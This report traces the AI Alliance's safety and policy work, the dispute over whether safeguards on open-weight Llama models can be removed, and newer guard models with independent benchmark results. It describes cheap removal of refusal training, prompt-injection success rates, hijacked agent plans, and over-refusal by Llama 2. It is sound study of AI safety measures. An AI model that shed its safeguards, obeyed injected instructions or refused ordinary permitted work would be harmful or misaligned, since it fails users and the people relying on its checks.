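There is little sign that outsiders adopted any of this. The Alliance hoped that the reference stack would become a "de-facto standard". Good First Issue's *The-AI-Alliance/trust-safety-evals*, a listing from December 2025, shows 12 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 2 forks (copies people make to work on the code themselves) for the project's public code. These are crude measures, since people can download software without starring or forking it. But the working group had more than 230 participants a year earlier, so most of its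 own participants had apparently not bookmarked the project. There is even less evidence of outside use for the guide and Safety BAT.

The group also invited proposals for new evaluations and began asking specialists which safety concerns matter most in fields such as finance and healthcare. Its evaluation work has since become more practical, and the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* now focuses on teaching programmers to write small "unit benchmarks" for parts of an AI application, much as they already write tests for parts of ordinary software.

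### The survey of members

At the end of 2024 Spisak, Greco and colleagues published a survey, *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety*. They say it covers 100 Alliance members, but count 110 responses. About half the responses came from enterprises, which made up 19% of the membership. Start-ups were the largest group of members, at 35%, but sent far fewer responses, so the results over-represent larger companies.

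Respondents mostly used AI for chatbots, coding assistants and summaries. They rated safety as a concern for their applications at about 8 out of 10, and put legal and regulatory reasons ahead of customer satisfaction. Most relied on their own staff and on NIST for knowledge of AI safety, and some turned to specialist vendors or cloud companies. Their tools included Granite Guardian, commercial products and programs they wrote themselves.

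The biggest gap they named was in testing. They did not trust the existing benchmarks, and they most wanted better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming and better guardrails. This supports the group's decision to work on evaluation. The alliance was also frank in reporting it, since it had set out to supply benchmarks. Spisak and colleagues added that safety had been "less of a focus" as companies and start-ups kept releasing open models.

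Two-thirds of respondents had not seen a use that was too risky to deploy, which Spisak and colleagues presented as "running counter to many narratives". The finding is weaker than it sounds, because a third of respondents apparently had seen such a use and the question was about products that businesses might want to launch. The narratives that worried safety researchers were mostly about people who would modify a model to cause harm, and a survey of Alliance members provides little evidence about them. Respondents said the survey had missed autonomous agents, the trustworthiness of data and suppliers, systemic risk and the evaluation of particular uses. The published list of their suggestions did not include the removal of safeguards, although Spisak and colleagues did recommend a paper on tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models.

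### Policy work and SB 1047

The Alliance was active in three American policy debates in 2024. The first followed from Biden's order, which asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, invited comments and received 362. The Alliance recommended that regulation follow independent research into marginal risk, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. In July the NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. The Alliance welcomed the advice.

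Also in July, NIST published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Among other things, it recommended that developers be able to monitor how people use a model and withdraw access to it. The AI Alliance objected in its comment that this contradicts "the very nature of open foundation models". It argued that each party should manage the risks it is best placed to manage, and that the deployer often knows more than the developer. For example, summarising a restaurant's lunch menu and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation are technically the same task, but the risks are very different.

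This is a good argument about deployers who want a safe product, but it fails for someone who downloads a model to cause harm, because that person is the deployer. If the developer has no duty to prevent misuse and the deployer is the one misusing the model, nobody in the Alliance's scheme is both willing and able to stop it. The Alliance's other argument, that NIST should consider only marginal risk, does apply to malicious users, but it requires evidence about each new model.

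California's Senate Bill 1047 brought the Alliance into conflict with safety organisations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a safety research organisation, among the bill's sponsors. The version the Alliance opposed in May 2024 covered models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and models with similar performance. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model and everything derived from it. A model without "hazardous capability" could qualify for lighter duties, but a capability counted even if it appeared only after experts had fine-tuned the model.

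The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that openness makes models safer because outsiders can find and fix flaws in them. It called the bill's main duties unworkable because developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded, and because fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything to the model", which would make the rule on hazardous capability nearly impossible to meet. No open model had yet reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the Alliance thought the bill would freeze open models at their 2024 level.

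The Alliance's argument uses the same facts that worry safety researchers. Seger and colleagues had concluded from them that developers should assess, before release, what a malicious user could turn the model into, but the Alliance concluded that the law should not hold developers responsible for what they can't control. The Alliance somewhat overstated its claim of impossibility. A developer can't test every modification, but it can fine-tune its own model for harmful purposes within a fixed budget and examine the results, as OpenAI did in 2025.

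The Alliance wanted legislators to regulate risky applications instead of models. If they did regulate models, it asked for a workable exemption, exceptions for open-source releases, and duties limited to cases where the developer has control. The final bill partly granted the last request, requiring developers to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives they controlled. The Alliance still favoured a veto, citing "undue burdens" on open-source development, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

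### A safety group inside an advocacy coalition

A coalition that lobbies against safety rules can use a safety group to tell legislators that its members are already dealing with the problem. The Alliance did this to some extent. In its statement against SB 1047, it described itself as a community that pools "resources, knowledge, and best practices to address safety concerns". In its comment to NIST, it recommended building on safety benchmarks from MLCommons, one of its members.

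That doesn't make the safety work a sham. The tools are free, and researchers from universities and non-profits took part. The safety group also published its members' distrust of safety benchmarks, which it probably would not have done if it existed only to reassure legislators. There is no evidence that the Alliance's advocates interfered with the safety group's findings. Their interests are easier to see in the choice of problems. The safety group worked on helping careful deployers, which fits the policy group's argument that deployers should carry most of the responsibility. Its main products did not address when a model is too dangerous to release, the question that would have been most awkward for the policy group.

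The Alliance answers partly that there is no conflict, because openness makes AI safer and defending open models is therefore itself safety work. This answer is circular for anyone who doubts that openness makes AI safer. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) also split into two non-profits, a research and education body with charitable status and a trade association for advocacy, technology and industry standards. It now places its safety research in the first, the AI Alliance Community. The two are legally separate, but the split gives the safety work little independence from the advocacy. IBM and Meta supplied the founding co-chairs of both boards, and the AI Alliance's *Leadership*, from 2026, names Annunziata as chairman of the Community and as the only board member of the association.

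Safety organisations said very little about the Alliance in public. At the launch, Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology told O'Brien that it was "completely irresponsible" to release open models without guardrails, but she was talking about the models, not the Alliance. Politico's article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a lobbying campaign "led by tech giants IBM and Meta". Members discussed the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people worried about AI risk. One reader found it "appalling" that lobbying could defeat careful safety work, but conceded that safety advocates had not been clear or convincing enough. The passage they discussed does not mention the Alliance.

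Few safety organisations joined, either. The founders closest to safety work were the Partnership on AI, which works on responsible practice, and MLCommons, which builds benchmarks. No founding member worked mainly on catastrophic risks from AI. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, gave the Alliance a guarded welcome, saying it was important that open science "contribute to safe and responsible AI". In its comment to the NTIA, the Partnership said that all foundation models, open or closed, need mitigations in proportion to their risk.

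### The Alliance in 2026

The Alliance now has more than 200 member organisations. Meta is still a member, but neither board includes anyone from the company. Yann LeCun, who was its chief AI scientist when the Alliance began, has left Meta to co-found a start-up and now advises the Alliance on science. Wampler, the IBM lead of the safety group, has become the Alliance's head of technology.

The trade association has become more combative. The AI Alliance tells prospective members that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open models. Membership fees will pay for a public awareness campaign and for "education" of Congress and the administration. The similarly named Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia led from July 2026, is a separate group.

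In April 2026 the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry, which has replaced safety tools as its most ambitious technical project. Tapestry is a platform on which institutions in different countries can jointly train open frontier models, meaning ones about as capable as the best available. The project completed its first milestone in September. If it succeeds, the Alliance's members will have to decide for themselves whether a frontier model is safe to release, a decision that SB 1047 would have regulated.

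## 2024: the objection that released safeguards can be removed, and the replies

On 23 July 2024, while the AI Alliance was campaigning against SB 1047, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, along with a third version of Llama Guard and several other safety tools. Critics doubted that such tools could stop the people they worried about most. Researchers had already undone the refusal training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while preserving its performance, according to *Public Safety*, a chapter of the July 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, a US government agency.

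### The argument

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A safeguard on a released model restrains only the people who choose to keep it.
2. The people whose misuse would be most dangerous will not keep it.
3. Publishing safeguards therefore does not reduce the risk from those people.

Filters clearly restrain only people who keep them, and given the $200 figure, the same is nearly true of refusal training. Research on durable safeguards aims to change that but had not succeeded by 2026, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the safeguards on released models as "relatively easy to remove".

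The claim about dangerous people holds for determined attackers but not for everyone with bad intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and a petty scammer might give up after a few refusals. But skill matters less once someone else has shared a modified copy, and by 2024 people were sharing modified Llama models.

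Someone could accept this conclusion and still agree with either of Meta's replies: that the tools make ordinary products safer, or that dangerous people would gain little from the model anyway.

### Transformer's essay

Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, made the bluntest version of the objection in November 2024. Its essay called Meta's safeguards "an elaborate fiction" and argued that none of the protections Meta advertised could stop anyone.

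Meta wrote in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) that it was building a "safety layer" into its reference system, a sample application that shows deployers how to combine the model with Llama Guard and other tools. Transformer objected that the layer was an optional download that users had to install themselves. That is true for anyone who takes only the weights, but Meta's sample comes with a default safety configuration, according to the July 2024 edition of the company's *Responsible Use Guide*. Deployers can still change that configuration, and a person planning harm has no reason to use the sample at all.

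Transformer wrote that users could remove the model's built-in guardrails in minutes, and that Meta's usage guidelines had not prevented "a wide range of illegal and harmful activities". It gave three examples. Indiana University researchers had found many AI hacking tools on the dark web that ran on modified versions of Llama 2. The security firm CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in an attack on a North American financial company. A ransomware criminal claimed to have used Llama to sift through stolen data.

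These examples show that criminals found Llama useful, but not that their crimes would have failed without it. The link to the attack on the financial company was only a suspicion. The ransomware use would also be hard for any safeguard to prevent, because sorting stolen documents looks much like sorting one's own.

Transformer conceded that releasing weights was not "inherently wrong" and that the benefits for research and wider access "might well outweigh the costs". It objected that Meta pretended to have control it had given up, and called the guardrails and policies "theatre" meant to provide "political cover". This is a fair description of the licence terms as a defence against criminals, but it is less fair to Llama Guard, which does block harmful messages for a deployer who runs it.

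### The licence and the Chinese military

Transformer was responding to a Reuters report from earlier that month. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions. Two of the institutions are part of the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Pomfret and Pang call the original model Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA, so it is unclear which model the researchers used.

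Meta's terms banned the use of its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned how much ChatBIT had achieved. Its makers had used only 100,000 dialogue records, which Pineau called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

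Pineau's comparison was misleading, because fine-tuning always takes far less data than pretraining. Her doubt about the result was more reasonable, because the Chinese researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some other models but did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters also could not confirm what the model could do or whether the army had put it into service.

Better refusals or filters would probably not have made much difference here. Summarising intelligence reports, for example, doesn't fall under any of the original Llama Guard's six categories. The licence was the safeguard that failed. Meta could declare the use unauthorised, but it had no account to close, and Pomfret and Pang wrote that it had "limited ways of enforcing" its terms on public models. Transformer asked Meta how it enforced them and how often, and got no reply. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies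 in Singapore, wrote in July 2025 that enforcement of Llama 3's ban on military use "remains a challenge".

The licence probably restrains companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a foreign army is unlikely to be deterred by it. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let the US military use its models, which Transformer saw as an attempt to change the subject.

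### Meta's cybersecurity tests of Llama 3

Transformer also quoted Meta's own research against the company. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested how much Llama 3 could help someone attack other people and how easily it could cause trouble for its deployers. The tests of phishing and of help for human hackers used versions of the model without refusal training or moderation. This was sensible, since an attacker who had removed the safeguards would have a similar model.

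In the phishing test, the model had to win a victim's trust and persuade them to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. Another language model played the victim. A language model also scored 250 conversations for each model, and four people rated a sample of ten from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The human raters gave the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 an average of 2.62 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama could help criminals run "moderately persuasive" phishing campaigns on a larger scale, but was unlikely to add to the risk from existing models. They acknowledged that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

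The hacking study used 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experts in attacking computer systems. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with a search engine and Llama 3. An attack had four phases, from finding out what was running on the machine to taking full control of it.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference in phases was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole attack. Wan and colleagues therefore reported no significant "uplift", meaning improvement in what an attacker can do, but acknowledged that the study could have detected only a large effect. A real 22% improvement for novices would matter, and the results don't rule it out. Everyone used the model in the second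 hour, so the first hour's practice could have inflated its apparent benefit, and some people's shortage of time could have reduced it.

Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 attack a simulated network on its own. In 85 runs it was good at finding services and open ports, but every attempt to break in failed. It did better on small programs with deliberate flaws, where it beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20%. Wan and colleagues had not tried fine-tuning the model for hacking or giving it better software to work with. This was a serious limitation, because researchers at Google had used such software to improve models' results on Meta's previous benchmark by up to 20 times. Meta's tests therefore probably underestimated what a skilled attacker could have done with Llama 3 in 2024. They are even weaker evidence about later open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that by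 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks.

The remaining tests concerned deployers. About 22% of prompt injections succeeded against the largest Llama 3, and results for other models were similar or worse. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) had reported success rates of 26% to 41%. Llama 3 models complied with 1% to 26% of clearly malicious requests, depending on the model and the test.

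The 26% that Transformer quoted as a sign of danger was the top of the range. When asked to run malicious code, the largest model complied only 1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4 Turbo. Compliance is also a poor measure of danger, as it was in the first CyberSecEval. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found that leading models complied with most requests for help with cyberattacks but were only moderately accurate. They argued that an estimate of risk should also consider whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they could do with it.

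Wan and colleagues recommended Llama Guard 3 against several of these problems, and wrote that they expected deployers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments of Llama 3 or other LLMs". Transformer called this "an astonishing example of wishful thinking", and it was wishful as a prediction about everyone who would download the model. Wan and colleagues were more careful elsewhere, writing that "benign" cloud hosts could reduce the risks with filters and monitoring. They also warned that real attackers would probably find ways around Llama Guard, which made monitoring important, but monitoring does not cover private copies of the model.

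### Meta's case for system-level safety

Meta trusted deployers because it held that safety belongs to the whole application, including its filters, permissions and logs, and not to the model alone. This view is called system-level safety. In its July 2024 guide, Meta distinguished it from model-level safety, which covers the choice of training data and the training on human feedback. Meta wrote that its approach "puts the developer in the driver seat", meaning the developer of the product.

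Like the AI Alliance, Meta argued that deployers are best placed to judge what suits their product. Its guide gives the example of a policy against helping with scams. If a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works, the model can refuse, which is safest, or explain in detail, which is most useful. A model that refuses too readily may also turn away someone who wants to know how to avoid identity theft. Meta thought some trade-off between safety and usefulness was probably unavoidable, and that deployers should decide the balance for their own audience.

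In its April account of how it built Llama 3 (Meta, 2024), Meta wrote that deployers had reported needless refusals by Llama 2, and that it had trained Llama 3 to refuse less often. Meta also argued that some protections work only if the model's developer provides them, and others only if the deployer does. It followed this advice in its own chatbot, Meta AI, by filtering both the user's prompt and the model's answer. For instance, if someone asked how to steal money from their boss, a filter would detect the request and the chatbot would decline to help.

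Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related argument in March 2024 in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. They pointed out that a phishing email can look just like an ordinary work email. The harm lies in the attachment or the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They therefore thought the main defences against misuse should be outside the model.

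Narayanan and Kapoor had different defences in mind from Meta's, so their argument supports Meta less than it seems to. Meta's filters are part of the application, so a malicious deployer can leave them out. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners that protect the victim's inbox. The attacker doesn't control those, so the objection about removable safeguards doesn't apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the rest of society would then have to pay for defences against a risk that AI developers helped to create.

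Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves allowed some exceptions. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful however they are used, so a model can refuse to produce them without knowing the context.

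### Filters in ordinary products

Filters do protect people who use ordinary products. When Wan and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to filter both the requests sent to the largest Llama 3 model and its answers, compliance with requests for help with cyberattacks fell by about half. However, the system also refused 10% of borderline but legitimate requests. Filtering only the answers reduced this to 2%. In the test with malicious code, Llama Guard 3 cut compliance to zero.

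NTIA explained that such tools can more easily prevent harms the deployer doesn't want, such as a security flaw in its own product, than harms the deployer intends. Meta's reply is therefore correct about deployers who want to be safe, but it does not address either premise of the objection. The announcement of the Llama 3.1 tools also does not give the number of deployers who were using the earlier ones.

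### Marginal risk

Meta's better reply about malicious users was that Llama would not help them much. In its comment to the government, Meta asked officials to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and existing technologies. NTIA's *Background*, another chapter of the July 2024 report, records that most commenters supported this marginal-risk approach. Supporters included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which does not sell AI models.

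Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out how to do this in six steps. An analyst should:

1. name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources
2. establish how great the risk is without open models
3. list the defences that already exist
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk
5. ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition
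6. state the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude that they were wrong. In their own assessment, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They considered the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, people could run the models on a phone or laptop, and there were few plausible defences. Pineau was one of the 25 co-authors, but the conclusions did not simply favour Meta.

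Before releasing Llama 3.1, Meta tried to measure its marginal risk by testing whether it helped low- and moderately skilled people plan chemical or biological attacks more than the internet did. Zuckerberg's 2023 reply to Tristan Harris had needed a comparison like this to support it. Meta reported no "meaningful uplift", but its announcement gave no figures. NTIA reached a similar view about the models of the time.

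This was a fairly strong answer to the objection in 2024. If a model gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, it matters less that they can remove its safeguards. But the answer depends on test results, so Meta had to show that it still held for each more capable model.

Small risks can also add up. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report warned that a long series of slight increases in risk could lead a developer to release an unacceptably dangerous model "inadvertently". Suppose each new model makes attackers 5% more effective than the last one did. Each release looks harmless compared with the previous one, but after ten releases attackers are 63% more effective than at the start. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers can do with a search engine and no AI, would reveal the total increase.

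NTIA supported the marginal-risk approach but thought it unwise to release an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe systems existed. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may arrive only after their release.

### Closed models can be tricked too

Defenders of open models could also point out that closed models can be misused. Transformer agreed that people could trick ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into helping with malicious activity. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safer, since its safeguards may fail too. Some of the tricks come from research on open models, where anyone can experiment without being watched. NTIA cited a method discovered on Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

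Transformer answered that a closed company can respond to misuse in ways Meta could not, by patching its model against a new trick, which forces attackers to keep finding others, and by banning the people responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the host of a closed model can give every user a correction at once. There is some evidence that closed companies' defences are improving. The International AI Safety Report's November 2025 update found that the success rate of prompt injection attacks had been falling, although skilled attackers still often got through.

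There is less evidence on bans. In their Normal Tech essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called monitoring a "notable potential safety advantage" of closed models. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at the attack that followed, while the model has to accept or refuse each request as it arrives. But they knew of little public evidence about how well companies monitored their users, apart from a report on how Microsoft and OpenAI had detected and disrupted hacking groups.

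Bans also become less useful as open-weight models improve, because a banned user can switch to one. This makes comparing open and closed models more complicated than either side allowed. Wan and colleagues compared Llama 3's phishing capabilities with GPT-4 Turbo's and found no added risk, but unlike a GPT-4 Turbo user, a phisher with a private copy of Llama 3 could not lose access. However, if good open-weight models are already available, keeping one more model closed would do little to stop that phisher.

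### Which users each side meant

Meta's tools and its case for system-level safety were about deployers who want safe products, while Transformer's objection was mostly about people who want to cause harm. Meta's answer about those people came from its uplift tests and did not depend on Llama Guard.

Neither side paid much attention to deployers who ship a model without adding safeguards. Wan and colleagues expected every deployment to include guardrails. Transformer dismissed the model's refusals because determined users could remove them in minutes, but careless deployers would mostly leave them in place.

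## 2024 to 2026: newer guard models and shared safety tools

While Meta and its critics argued over Llama Guard, other developers built their own guard models. By August 2026, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral had each released at least one. These models gave careful deployers better filters, and the newest can enforce a policy the deployer has written.

### What the new tools added

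| Tool | Maker | Released | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 and 3 | Meta | 2024 | Better coverage of other languages |
| ShieldGemma | Google | July 2024 | Returns a score and accepts a deployer's policy |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | December 2024 | Also flags answers that the source documents don't support |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | Checks images as well as text |
| LlamaFirewall | Meta | April 2025 | Combines several checks for AI agents |
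| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Autumn 2025 | Adds a "controversial" label and checks text as it appears |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | Reasons from a written policy |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | August 2026 | Answers a yes/no question about a policy in one step |

IBM trained its guard model to detect wrong answers as well as harmful ones. Many companies connect a chatbot to their own documents so it can answer from them. Such a chatbot might tell a customer that she has 60 days to return a product when the company allows 30. The first Llama Guard would have passed this answer because it contains no violence or crime. IBM's model is trained to compare the answer with the documents. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that in IBM's own tests, the model scored 0.854 at this task and 0.871 at detecting harmful content, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. IBM has since added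 checks for mistakes in how AI agents call tools.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba that adds the label "controversial" for content that some products would allow and others would not. The deployer decides whether to block it. To find examples, the team trained a strict model and a lenient one on half of its data, varying the mix of safe and unsafe samples, and ran both on the other half. It applied the new label where the two models disagreed.

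A second, streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. Chatbots usually display text a few words at a time, so a filter that waits for the complete answer must either delay the reply or act after the user has read part of it. The streaming version classifies every token, so the application can stop the answer midway.

Meta built LlamaFirewall to protect agents, which are models that use tools and act on a user's behalf. It has three parts (The Hacker News, 2025). Prompt Guard 2 scans incoming text for jailbreaks and prompt injections, Agent Alignment Checks inspects the agent's written reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its plan, and CodeShield scans the code the agent writes. If Prompt Guard 2 misses an instruction hidden in an email, the reasoning check may still flag a plan unrelated to the user's request. Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*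 describes this check as the first open-source tool to audit a model's reasoning in real time as a defence against prompt injection. LlamaFirewall was also Meta's fullest response to Willison, who had complained in 2023 that Purple Llama neglected prompt injection.

Nvidia had published a related toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, in 2023. It is software rather than a guard model, and developers use it to write "programmable rails", which are rules for what an application may discuss and do.

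### From fixed categories to a written policy

To make an ordinary safety classifier, people label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the model learns to reproduce their labels. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier is not given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. A developer who wants a different rule must collect new examples and retrain it. The categories also reflect the maker's judgements. Qwen3Guard's list includes "politically sensitive topics", which covers false information about government actions, historical events and public figures. A deployer outside China may want to define that category differently or leave it out.

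OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the content to be checked, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether the content breaks the policy. One of OpenAI's examples is a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum's owner could write a page defining what counts, perhaps banning links to cheating software but allowing complaints about cheats. If the model flagged complaints, the owner could read its reasoning, look for the sentence in the policy that caused the mistake, and rewrite it. The model would apply the revised policy to the next post without retraining.

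OpenAI had developed this method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. It prepared the public version, gpt-oss-safeguard, with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that builds open-source safety software. McKay values ROOST at $27 million in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST helped work out what developers needed, tested the model, co-wrote a guide to drafting policies and set up a forum for safety staff to share results. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) announced the release of "one of the core components of OpenAI's safety stack". This slightly exaggerated what was released, because OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an implementation of the same approach and lists Safety Reasoner as a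 separate model in its test results.

Supplying the rules at the time of use was also an older idea than the launch suggested. The first Llama Guard read its list of categories from the prompt, and ShieldGemma accepted a deployer's policy in 2024. But Meta had trained Llama Guard on only six kinds of harm, which did little to prepare it for unfamiliar rules. OpenAI and Mistral trained their models specifically to apply unfamiliar policies.

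Mistral's method is the easiest to follow in detail. A deployer gives Shieldstral an instruction about how strict to be, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, compute the result from the raw scores that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no", here called z_yes and z_no:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

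The value of s is 0.5 if the two raw scores are equal and about 0.88 if the "yes" score is 2 higher. The standard threshold is 0.5, but the deployer can change it.

Mistral used about 54 million training samples, most of them from public safety datasets that it converted into this question format. For another 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. One such text urges someone to set a house on fire while its occupants sleep. Mistral paired it with a question about physical violence, where the right answer is "yes", and one about a neighbouring category, where the right answer is "no". The model therefore could not succeed just by learning that the text was generally bad. In development tests on unfamiliar categories, these pairs raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 61 to 84 out of 100.

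### What the flexibility costs

One drawback of gpt-oss-safeguard is its accuracy on familiar harms. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and recommends training one for more complex risks. A company with one stable policy and plenty of labelled data may have no reason to switch to gpt-oss-safeguard.

A model that reasons before it answers is also slow. In its own products, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers on everything and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Deployers of gpt-oss-safeguard can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model's download page. Mistral left the reasoning out, so Shieldstral produces one word instead of a long text. On Mistral's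 test of 52 narrowly defined harms, it scored 91.3 with 3 billion parameters, against 94.1 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. For a busy service, the speed seems worth the slightly lower score, although Mistral designed the test.

It is harder to judge whether a filter treats broad and narrow categories consistently. A filter that recognises hate speech and discrimination should also recognise both as attacks on groups. In Mistral's results, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90 on hate speech and 95 on discrimination but only 65 on the broader category. Shieldstral scored above 90 on both genocide and violent threats but 73 on "mass violence", which comprises the two. Mistral tested each category against harmful text from a neighbouring category, and the broader categories had different neighbours, so the drops may partly reflect a harder test. They still suggest that a deployer can't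 assume a filter given a general rule will catch the specific cases the rule covers.

The wording of an instruction can also affect a model's accuracy. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested four general-purpose models with three versions of an instruction to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 74.5% of the time with the shortest version and 84.5% with either longer one, while GPT-5.2 fell from 93.9% with the shortest version to 86.1% with a longer one. Any model that follows written instructions, including a guard model, may have the same weakness. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which it wrote with ROOST, gives advice on policy length. Mistral varied the phrasing of its training questions to make Shieldstral less sensitive to wording. A deployer who edits a policy should rerun a fixed set of test cases.

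### Independent comparisons

Makers' tests are a poor guide to which filter is best, since makers' own filters tend to win them. *BELLS-O* is the broadest independent comparison. None of its three researchers sells guard models. Mariaccia works at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The team ran 24 systems on 300 plainly harmless requests and 1,100 plainly harmful ones, which covered 11 categories including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. A second test used 1,300 exchanges to assess the filters on models' answers. They ran each test five times and timed the systems in a separate run.

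| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers caught | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b (a general model) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.72 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict setting | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.51 |
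| Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 87.6% | 0.1% | 87.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.03 |

Meta, which started the field, had fallen well behind. Llama Guard 4 missed almost three in ten requests that the researchers considered unambiguously harmful. Google's result is for its smallest ShieldGemma text model, so it is a slightly unfair measure of ShieldGemma as a whole. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard probably performs best for its size, since it came within about three points of the leader and can run on very modest hardware.

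The test measured general harm, so it did not assess gpt-oss-safeguard's main strength, which is applying a deployer's own rules. It still showed that OpenAI's extra training worked, since the safeguard version caught 89% of the harmful requests, while the ordinary gpt-oss-20b caught 62% and often returned no verdict.

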